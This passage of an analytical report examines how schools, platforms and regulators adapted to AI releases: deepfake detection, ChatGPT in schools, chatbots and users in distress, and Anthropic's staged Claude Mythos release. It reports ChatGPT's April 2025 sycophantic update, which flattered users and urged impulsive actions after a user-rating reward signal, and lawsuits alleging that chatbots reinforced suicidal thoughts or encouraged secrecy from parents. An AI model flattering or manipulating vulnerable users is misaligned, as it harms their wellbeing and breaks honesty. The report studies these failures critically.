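The tips pointed out common errors, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and garbled text. Only the two groups that read tips without playing a game did significantly better than the control group. After two weeks, no group did significantly better. The tip groups were still about five points ahead, but fewer people took part, so that lead could be either a small lasting benefit or chance.

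The practice group comes closest to testing the effect of exposure. Its members judged ten images, learned after each one whether they were right, and got no advice on what to look for. They did no better than people with no practice. People see far more than ten images online in a year, but they rarely find out whether they judged them correctly.

Training may also increase false alarms. The group that saw tips with examples correctly identified real images less often than the control group, by four percentage points. Geissler and colleagues concluded that the tips had not made people more sceptical, but their statistical test was inconclusive. If the difference is real, then in a set of 1,000 items, 50 of them fake, someone who had seen the tips would catch about six more fakes but wrongly flag about 38 more real items.

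Reviews of other training show modest gains at best. Diel and colleagues found that people averaged 65.1 per cent accuracy when researchers tried to improve detection, but some of those experiments gave people help from software during the test. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) put the figure for faces at 62.2 per cent. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found mixed results.

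Helping people reject particular false news stories may not teach them to spot others. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week experiment with 67 people. Talking to an AI system made them less likely to believe the false stories they discussed, but they did not become better at judging new stories alone. Phishing training at UC San Diego Health similarly had little effect on what staff did later.

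Warnings alone do even less. Kim and Kim cite work by Köbis and colleagues, who found that people got no better at detecting deepfakes when they were made aware of the problem or paid for accuracy. The reveal in the full Obama video made viewers less uncertain, but it did not reduce the number who believed the insult was real.

### Labels and provenance

Labels could help because viewers would not have to spot AI-made content themselves. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of British adults, who considered information less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label had few wider effects. A label that shows only how something was made can therefore make people doubt accurate information too.

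An experiment can separate better judgement from reliance on the label only if it combines true and false claims with both human-made and AI images, as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) does. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research of this kind. In one experiment, labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, but they also made participants more willing to believe false claims with human-made images and more doubtful of true claims with labelled images. Earlier research on warning labels found that unlabelled items gained credibility even when participants knew how the labels worked, so explaining the labelling policy does not solve the problem of greater belief in false claims with human-made images.

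The wording of a label also matters. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, labels that describe how a post was made and labels that warn it could mislead both reduce belief in misleading posts, but the warnings are better at discouraging people from sharing them. Someone has to judge whether a post is misleading before adding such a warning, and American platforms have been giving up that kind of decision.

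Provenance systems record where a file came from, so people do not have to guess from its appearance. The C2PA standard attaches information about a file's origin and editing, while Google's SynthID hides a signal in AI-made material during generation. But Elmas notes that social media sites often strip the attached information, and that attackers who know how a hidden signal works can remove or forge it in more than 80 per cent of cases.

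Viewers would also need to check the records of an item's origin. Of the comments on r/RealOrAI that gave a reason, only 4 per cent described an attempt to trace the item to its source, while 70 per cent were based on how it looked or sounded. Platforms could check the records for viewers, much as email providers check a sender's domain. But until most cameras, editing programs and AI generators attach these records and most platforms preserve them, a missing record will be of little help in judging whether an item is real.

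## ChatGPT in schools

American schools had no warning before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, in the middle of the school year. Students could now use a free program to write an essay or complete a maths worksheet. Teachers had to grade homework that a chatbot might have written, and most people are poor at recognising AI-made text. Students who have a chatbot do their work may also learn less from it. Schools have since had four years to adapt, and they have more direct experience of the technology than almost any other institution.

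### Two rounds of bans

Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, banned ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland did the same. The bans did not last (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for students, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026).

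In March 2026, New York proposed new guidelines that sorted uses of AI by risk into traffic-light colors. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents and teachers protested, and in June Kamar Samuels, by then the chancellor, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year ban on student use of generative AI through eighth grade. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that the ban covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's students. It exempts students with disabilities and those learning English, and high schools may still use some approved tools. Los Angeles went further that week and blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, also for a year. *LAUSD students barred from AI use*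 (Dale, 2026) reports that the decision surprised even the school board.

### Training and policies lagged behind use

Between the two rounds of bans, most districts neither banned AI nor gave students clear rules. The best record of this period comes from RAND, an American research organisation that surveys teachers, principals and district leaders. In autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, only 5 per cent of districts had an AI policy for students, according to CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI*. District leaders interviewed for *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) said they were concentrating more on getting teachers to use AI, because it could make teachers' jobs easier, than on setting rules for students.

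Teacher training then spread quickly. Banerji (2025) reported RAND's figures for districts, and Education Week (2025) surveyed teachers. The figures on school policies come from RAND and eSchool News (2026).

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts that had trained teachers (autumn) | 23% | 48% | Nearly 75%, if districts kept to their plans |
| Teachers who had attended at least one session (autumn) | 13% | 42% | 50% |
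| Principals reporting AI guidance or a policy | 18% (2023–24 school year) | No figure | 45% (spring) |

The two figures for principals are not strictly comparable, because the earlier survey asked about guidance and the later one asked about policies. A district also counts as having trained its teachers even if many never attended a session.

Students' use of AI grew faster than teacher training. Between May and December 2025, the share of middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 per cent, according to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). Most of the increase came from middle and high schools. The share of teachers with any training rose 8 points in a year. In spring 2025, more than 80 per cent of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

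*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) reports similar results from a separate survey of 1,254 principals. Teachers were using AI in 90 per cent of schools by June 2025, but only about 64 per cent of schools had given staff any training. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 58 per cent of principals said they still had no written policy. The principals answered questions about earlier years from memory, and 6 per cent reported that teachers were already using generative AI in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The early figures are therefore doubtful, but the gap between use and training in 2025 is too large for poor memory to explain.

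Schools may also have AI policies that people don't understand. Only 6 per cent of teachers called their school's policy clear, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in Constantin (2026), *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*.

#### Richer and poorer districts

Poorer districts were slower to train teachers on AI. In autumn 2024, 67 per cent of low-poverty districts had done so, compared with 39 per cent of high-poverty ones. RAND projected from districts' plans that by autumn 2025 nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers, but only about six in ten high-poverty districts (Education Week (2025)). High-poverty districts would therefore still be more than a year behind, even if they kept to their plans.

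Campos and Singleton combined policies, training, tools and other measures into an index of how far schools had integrated AI. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower. District size accounted for about a third of that gap among public schools, while spending per student explained little of it. Writing a policy for three schools takes a small district almost as much work as writing one for hundreds takes a large district.

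State governments could do this work for small districts. Louisiana published guidance in August 2024, and a principal there told Education Week (2026) that clear rules "liberate" teachers by letting them quickly see what is acceptable. But in most states, action on AI in schools was still ad hoc and fragmented in September 2026, according to *Leading Through Uncertainty* (2026), a report from CRPE, an education research centre at Arizona State University.

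Students are also divided by family income. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that these parents also encourage their teenagers to use it more. This could help or harm richer students, depending on how they use it.

### Detectors and false accusations

Many schools and universities began using AI-writing detectors before anyone had tested them properly. OpenAI soon withdrew its classifier because it was too inaccurate. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker was already common in education, added an AI detector in April 2023 and said it wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of human-written documents. Vanderbilt University, which had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, calculated that even a 1 per cent error rate would have meant about 750 false flags. The university switched the detector off in August 2023.

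Students writing in a second language were far more likely than others to face a false accusation. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled about 61 per cent of these essays as AI-made, but they correctly classified nearly all of a set of essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. When Liang's team asked ChatGPT to enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the share of false flags fell to about 12 per cent, so a student could avoid suspicion by using ChatGPT. The study was small and did not test Turnitin's detector, but it gave schools ample reason not to punish a student because of a detector's score.

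The best detectors have since improved a great deal. In 2025, Pangram matched a panel of experienced chatbot users, and economists at the University of Chicago found that it made very few mistakes on longer passages. But nearly half of the principals in Campos and Singleton's survey encouraged students to use AI within rules. A detector can show that a chatbot probably wrote a paragraph, but it cannot show whether the assignment allowed that or how much the student understood. In RAND's 2025 surveys, half of students worried about being falsely accused of cheating with AI. Schools can avoid much of this by having students write in class or explain their work aloud, although both take up teaching time.

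### What happens to learning

The most informative early experiment took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to practise maths in one of three ways. Some used only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the maths curriculum in three grades, and each ended with an exam that students took without AI.

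| Compared with students who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Later exam score without AI | 17% lower | No significant difference |

These are relative changes, so if students without AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, a 17 per cent loss would lower the average to about 50. Students had used GPT Base as a "crutch", often just asking for the answer. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed the loss, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those without AI, despite doing far better in practice. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, which is a serious problem for any argument that people learn the risks of a technology by using it.

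A larger study from China suggests that the loss can also occur outside an experiment. David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu analysed 30 months of data on more than 26,000 students in grades 7 to 12, comparing those who started using AI at different times. They estimated that AI reduced homework time and raised homework grades, but lowered closed-book exam scores by about 20 per cent. Schwartz (2026) cites this study in *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most* to argue that schoolchildren should have no access to general-purpose chatbots. However, the students chose when to start using AI, and some may have done so because they were already falling behind, which would make the estimated drop in exam scores too large.

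Other experiments show that AI does not always reduce learning. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand something new than when they used it to produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject with or without AI, and those with AI knew more immediately afterward and a week later.

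The review also casts doubt on the idea that a good tutor should withhold answers. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who got hints first. GPT Tutor may have worked because teachers wrote its guidance, not because it made students wait. The two results could also differ because of the students' ages or the material. A school choosing a product in 2026 therefore still had no reliable general rule about which kind was safe.

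### Why four years of use taught so little

The 52 causal studies made up about 3 per cent of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in the Stanford team's collection. That share overstates the evidence on schools, because most of the newer experiments involved university students. The review's March 2026 edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found no strong causal study of AI's effects on American schoolchildren. The November edition added five. The team searched mainly among preprints and may have missed work published elsewhere, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that causal studies are scarce.

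Public release made good research harder, because when every student can use ChatGPT from the same day, researchers have no group without access to compare them with. One team in the review got around this by using an American maths platform, which offered a comparison that most schools lack. Some problems were in text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and on supervised tests they did relatively worse on the text problems.

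Many experiments were also too short to show whether learning gains last. Some took only 20 minutes, and the evidence still does not show whether gains persist for longer than about a week. Meanwhile, the products kept changing. Bastani's team tested GPT-4 in 2023, but students had moved on to newer models by the time a journal published the results in 2025.

Schools did little to fill the gap. New York officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Individual teachers experimented, but a teacher whose students all use the same chatbot can't tell how they would have done without it. Asking the students helps only a little, because they often enjoy working with AI even when it doesn't help them learn more. Chris Agnew, one of the reviewers at Stanford, told Getting Down to Facts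 that states should identify and fund promising uses instead of leaving teachers and schools to act on their own.

### Whether the new bans reflect experience

New York's 2026 restrictions suggest that its schools did adapt somewhat, even though New York and Los Angeles both ended up roughly where they began. New York's new policy is more considered than its first. It treats younger and older students differently, protects uses that help disabled students, limits what teachers may do with AI, and covers AI features inside other software (38 programs so far). The coalition that campaigned for it included teachers who had watched students use these tools. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in the coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that the movement reflected "what parents and teachers are seeing in their schools".

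Los Angeles showed less sign of having learned from experience. It applied one rule to every age group and announced it without preparing its board. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that campaigners in both cities were also worried about privacy and students' well-being. The bans were therefore not only a response to evidence on learning.

In any case, that evidence is a poor match for the bans. Bastani's students were in high school, where New York still allows some AI, and hardly any strong studies cover young children. A precaution for young children is still reasonable, because they have basic skills to lose and little need for a chatbot. But much of the apparent damage in the Chinese study came through homework, and blocking AI on school devices does not stop a student from using a phone at home. For this reason, Ross (2026) argues in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD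 AI Moratoriums Mean* that schools must teach students which thinking to do for themselves. In December, Los Angeles was also still in dispute with Google over the AI answers that appear above search results, which students can copy without opening a chatbot.

New York's policy is best described as adaptation based on experience without measurement. The New York coalition has already complained that the policy lacks measures for judging AI tools. Both cities have given themselves a year to write longer-term rules, and they could learn more in that year than in the previous four if they compare exam results in schools with different levels of access.

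### Whether schools needed the public release

Defenders of early release can reasonably reply that teachers needed access to learn any of this. GPT-3 had been open to the public for a year before ChatGPT and could already write a passable school essay, yet few schools responded. Schools acted within weeks once millions of people were using a chatbot. Researchers might also never have thought to test some of what followed. For instance, visitors from the non-profit Instruction Partners watched students type a question into Google and paste in the AI-written answer, usually without reading it.

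This is good evidence that release got schools' attention, but weaker evidence that it taught them what to do. The clearest early finding, that an ordinary chatbot can raise practice scores while lowering exam scores, came from a study of fewer than 1,000 students at one school. The researchers needed a working model and control over who used it, but they did not need hundreds of millions of other people to have access. OpenAI could have arranged similar trials with schools before launch and published the results. Many schools would probably have ignored the results, as they ignored GPT-3, but districts that wanted to prepare could have used them to plan, rather than just choosing between blocking ChatGPT and embracing it.

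| Date | ChatGPT in schools |
|---|---|
| Public availability | November 30, 2022 |
| First documented harm | December 2022 for cheating, when a professor at Furman University in South Carolina reported a ChatGPT essay; July 2024 for a measured loss of learning |
| First dedicated defence | December 2022, with the Los Angeles ban |
| Defence reaching most of those exposed | Not yet |
| Measured fall in harm | None found |

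The response lag for cheating was a few weeks at most. For loss of learning it was negative, because Los Angeles acted about nineteen months before Bastani's team published its results. The coverage lag has lasted four years so far. Teacher training comes closest to ending it. Half of teachers had attended a session by autumn 2025, but most students had still received no explicit teaching on how to use AI without learning less.

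## Chatbots and users in distress

A school can check whether chatbots are harming its students by setting an exam without them. Harm to people in emotional distress is harder to detect because it happens in private conversations and affects a small share of users. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT before anyone knew roughly how large the problem was. Advocates of iterative deployment expect mass use to reveal such problems. It did in this case, but OpenAI could act on what it saw years before most families, doctors and regulators could.

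### Early signs from companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Replika opened to the public in 2017. Character.AI, which lets users design their own characters, followed in September 2022. That December, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study of what Replika users had written on Reddit. Some felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet, and their dependence on it was harming their mental health.

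In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot on an app called Chai, and his widow blamed the chatbot.

Some users also seemed to benefit. In a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in January 2024, about 3 per cent said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These answers are self-reported, but they give reason to doubt that removing such apps would make every user safer.

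In August 2024, OpenAI warned in its safety report on GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that users might come to rely on the model emotionally.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. Her complaint alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Several more families sued, and the company settled in 2026 for an undisclosed amount (Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

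In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits. In June Florida had become the first state to sue it, and 42 states were investigating, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On October 14 eight more states sued. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleged that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children and that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes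 a day on ChatGPT (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend. The states are suing mainly under consumer protection law, so the verdicts may depend more on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product than on what caused a particular death.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

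The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer leads by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

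OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- A small group of users tried the update in a trial, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

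Users then posted examples of absurd praise on social media. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback. The company promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to add tests for sycophancy.

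OpenAI quickly learned something useful from this, which is good evidence that release can expose faults that laboratory testing misses. But OpenAI had other ways to find this fault. Its testers had sensed it, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, though their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. A longer trial might also have helped, because people's first impressions of a friendly chatbot are a poor guide to how they feel about it later.

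OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. But Garcia had sued Character.AI over much the same kind of use six months before the update. OpenAI's repair was also narrow, because it only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Raine died two weeks before the update, so his parents' lawsuit concerns earlier versions as well.

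### How many users show signs of crisis

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The percentages below are OpenAI's, and the numbers of people are based on the figure of 800 million weekly users in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025).

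| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one group. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledged, because searching for rare conversations raises the same false-alarm problem as detecting AI-written text. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not suicidal, those mistakes would equal 0.1 per cent of users, two-thirds of the reported figure.

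The estimates show how often ChatGPT's response could matter, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5 per cent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and many of them will talk to whatever is available.

### The response outside OpenAI

Most defences arrived after the first lawsuits.

| Date | Defence |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy's order against Replika |
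| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress |
| November 2025 | New York's first companion chatbot law takes effect; Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | California's companion chatbot law takes effect |
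| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards |
| January 2027 | New York's stricter law for minors is due to take effect |

OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raine family sued. It also began moving conversations in which users showed acute distress to models that applied its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The controls help only if a parent knows about the account and sets them up.

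California's law, which Garcia campaigned for, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users known to be minors to take a break. Other states copied much of this. By September 2026 twelve states had passed such laws, all of which require a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Only Oregon's law requires a chatbot's response to follow clinical best practice when a user remains suicidal after getting crisis information. Nine of the twelve laws do not take effect until 2027.

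Legislators then moved from warnings to the design of the chatbots. In September 2026 California required developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to independent audits. New York followed in October with a ban on twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors. Under the ban, a chatbot must not suggest to a child that it has emotions, use flattery or encourage secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that some of these categories were too vague to separate ordinary conversation from banned behaviour. Companies must also check users' ages and offer a method that does not require government-issued identification (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

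### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It told the court that its high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)).

The company's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. State attorneys general said it held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale (Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Jones reports that in tests by two consumer groups, one of the site's chatbots had posed as a therapist and promised to keep whatever the user shared private.

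On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a company formed less than three weeks earlier, had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the chatbots will keep running, and the buyer will not receive any accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

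Jones argued that the court should pause the sale, because deleting children's chats would not remove what the company's models had learned from them. In earlier cases the FTC had made companies destroy models they had built with improperly obtained data.

### Loneliness and dependence

Lawsuits concern individual tragedies. Researchers have mostly studied milder effects in larger groups, and their results depend on how long they watched.

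Chatbots can reduce loneliness over a few minutes or days. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the decline. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the two people had first met briefly face to face.

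Two larger trials lasted four weeks. In one, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also can't show how participants would have felt without a chatbot, because everyone used one.

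*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) came closer to isolating a cause. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted an open-weight model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

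At first, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to the warmer models were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

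The trial also helps explain OpenAI's mistake in April, because a company that relies on first impressions will overestimate how much people want a warm chatbot in the long run. Kirk and colleagues tested warmth rather than agreement, but OpenAI had also relied on short-term approval. Users outside the trial can become attached to a chatbot too. Many protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

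Studies of real-world use are larger but give weaker evidence about cause and effect. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral ways, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research on social media posts in which users of AI companions reported emotional support but also expressed more signs of poor mental health.

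This evidence doesn't establish whether chatbots cause suicides or psychosis. If the participants in Fang's trial resembled ChatGPT's users, only one or two of the 981 would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A trial to study such people would need hundreds of thousands of participants, and deliberately exposing them to a more dangerous chatbot would be unethical. Mass use can therefore provide evidence about rare and severe harms that small trials would miss.

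### Whether the safeguards reduced harm

The best evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI. It estimated that after an update on October 3, 2025, ChatGPT gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. The baseline was the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses.

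Improvements of this size are encouraging, and OpenAI used more than 170 clinicians to help define and judge good responses. But the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and OpenAI chose the standards and counted the results itself. The most important limitation is that OpenAI measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether fewer users hurt themselves, became delusional or withdrew from other people.

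There is even less evidence on the other defences. Character.AI's ban depended on identifying minors, and a year later minors still held about a tenth of its American accounts, though some of these may have been inactive or used only for features the ban allowed. Cases often reach court long after the events, so the many lawsuits of 2026 do not prove that the safeguards failed either.

The new state laws could produce better evidence. Nine take effect in 2027, so researchers could compare those states with others before and after the change. This comparison would be hard if companies apply the same safeguards nationwide, but users in every state would then get the protection sooner.

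### Who could see the harm

Only OpenAI could search millions of conversations for signs of distress, change its model and count the bad responses again. The MIT researchers depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI published its estimates almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. A doctor might hear about a chatbot from one patient but could not tell whether thousands of others had the same problem.

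Families and regulators learned about the harm mainly from journalists and court filings. Garcia's lawsuit gave legislators a specific case, and California's bill followed three months later. Earlier research on Replika had not led to any American law. As with sexual deepfakes, visible harm prompted more action than a warning. But in this case, the company best placed to see the harm could have published what it saw much sooner.

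California will make a small part of this record public from July 2027, when companies must begin reporting each year how many times their chatbots referred users to crisis services. That number could fall either because fewer users are in crisis or because the software misses more of them, so it will need careful interpretation.

| Date | Chatbots and distress in general | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
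| Public availability | 2017 for Replika; November 2022 for ChatGPT | April 24–25, 2025 |
| First documented harm | December 2022, with the study of Replika users | Complaints within days, but no confirmed injury |
| First dedicated defence | February 2023 in Italy; November 2025 for the first US state law | April 27, 2025 |
| Defence reaching most of those exposed | Not yet; perhaps October 2025 for ChatGPT users | About April 29, 2025 |
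| Measured fall in harm | None found | Unknown, because nobody measured the harm |

The response lag was two months if Italy's order counts, and almost three years for an American law. The three state laws in force by September 2026 covered just under 20% of Americans, and all twelve would cover about 30%.

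## Early access for defenders: Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The staged release of GPT-2 showed little about whether a delay protects people. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in 2026 is a better test because the danger was clear from the start. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept it from the public and, from April, gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme is the clearest recent case of a developer deliberately using an adaptation buffer.

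The partners found thousands of serious flaws before the public could use any model of this class. But the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software could not fix flaws as fast as the model found them. When AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn, attackers mostly used weaknesses that Glasswing did not address.

### From internal use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on February 24, 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures blog. Anthropic announced the launch on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), by which time some partners had already worked with the model for several weeks. The announcement lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access, and committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million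 in donations to open-source security groups.

Access then widened in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | About 50 partner organisations |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| June 9 | The public, to a version called Fable 5 that blocks hacking work; Glasswing partners, to a version called Mythos 5 without that block |
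| August 21 | Business customers, through a product that scans their code with Mythos 5 but gives them no direct access to it |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

The organisations that joined in June worked in fields such as power, water and health care, which the first group had mostly left out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

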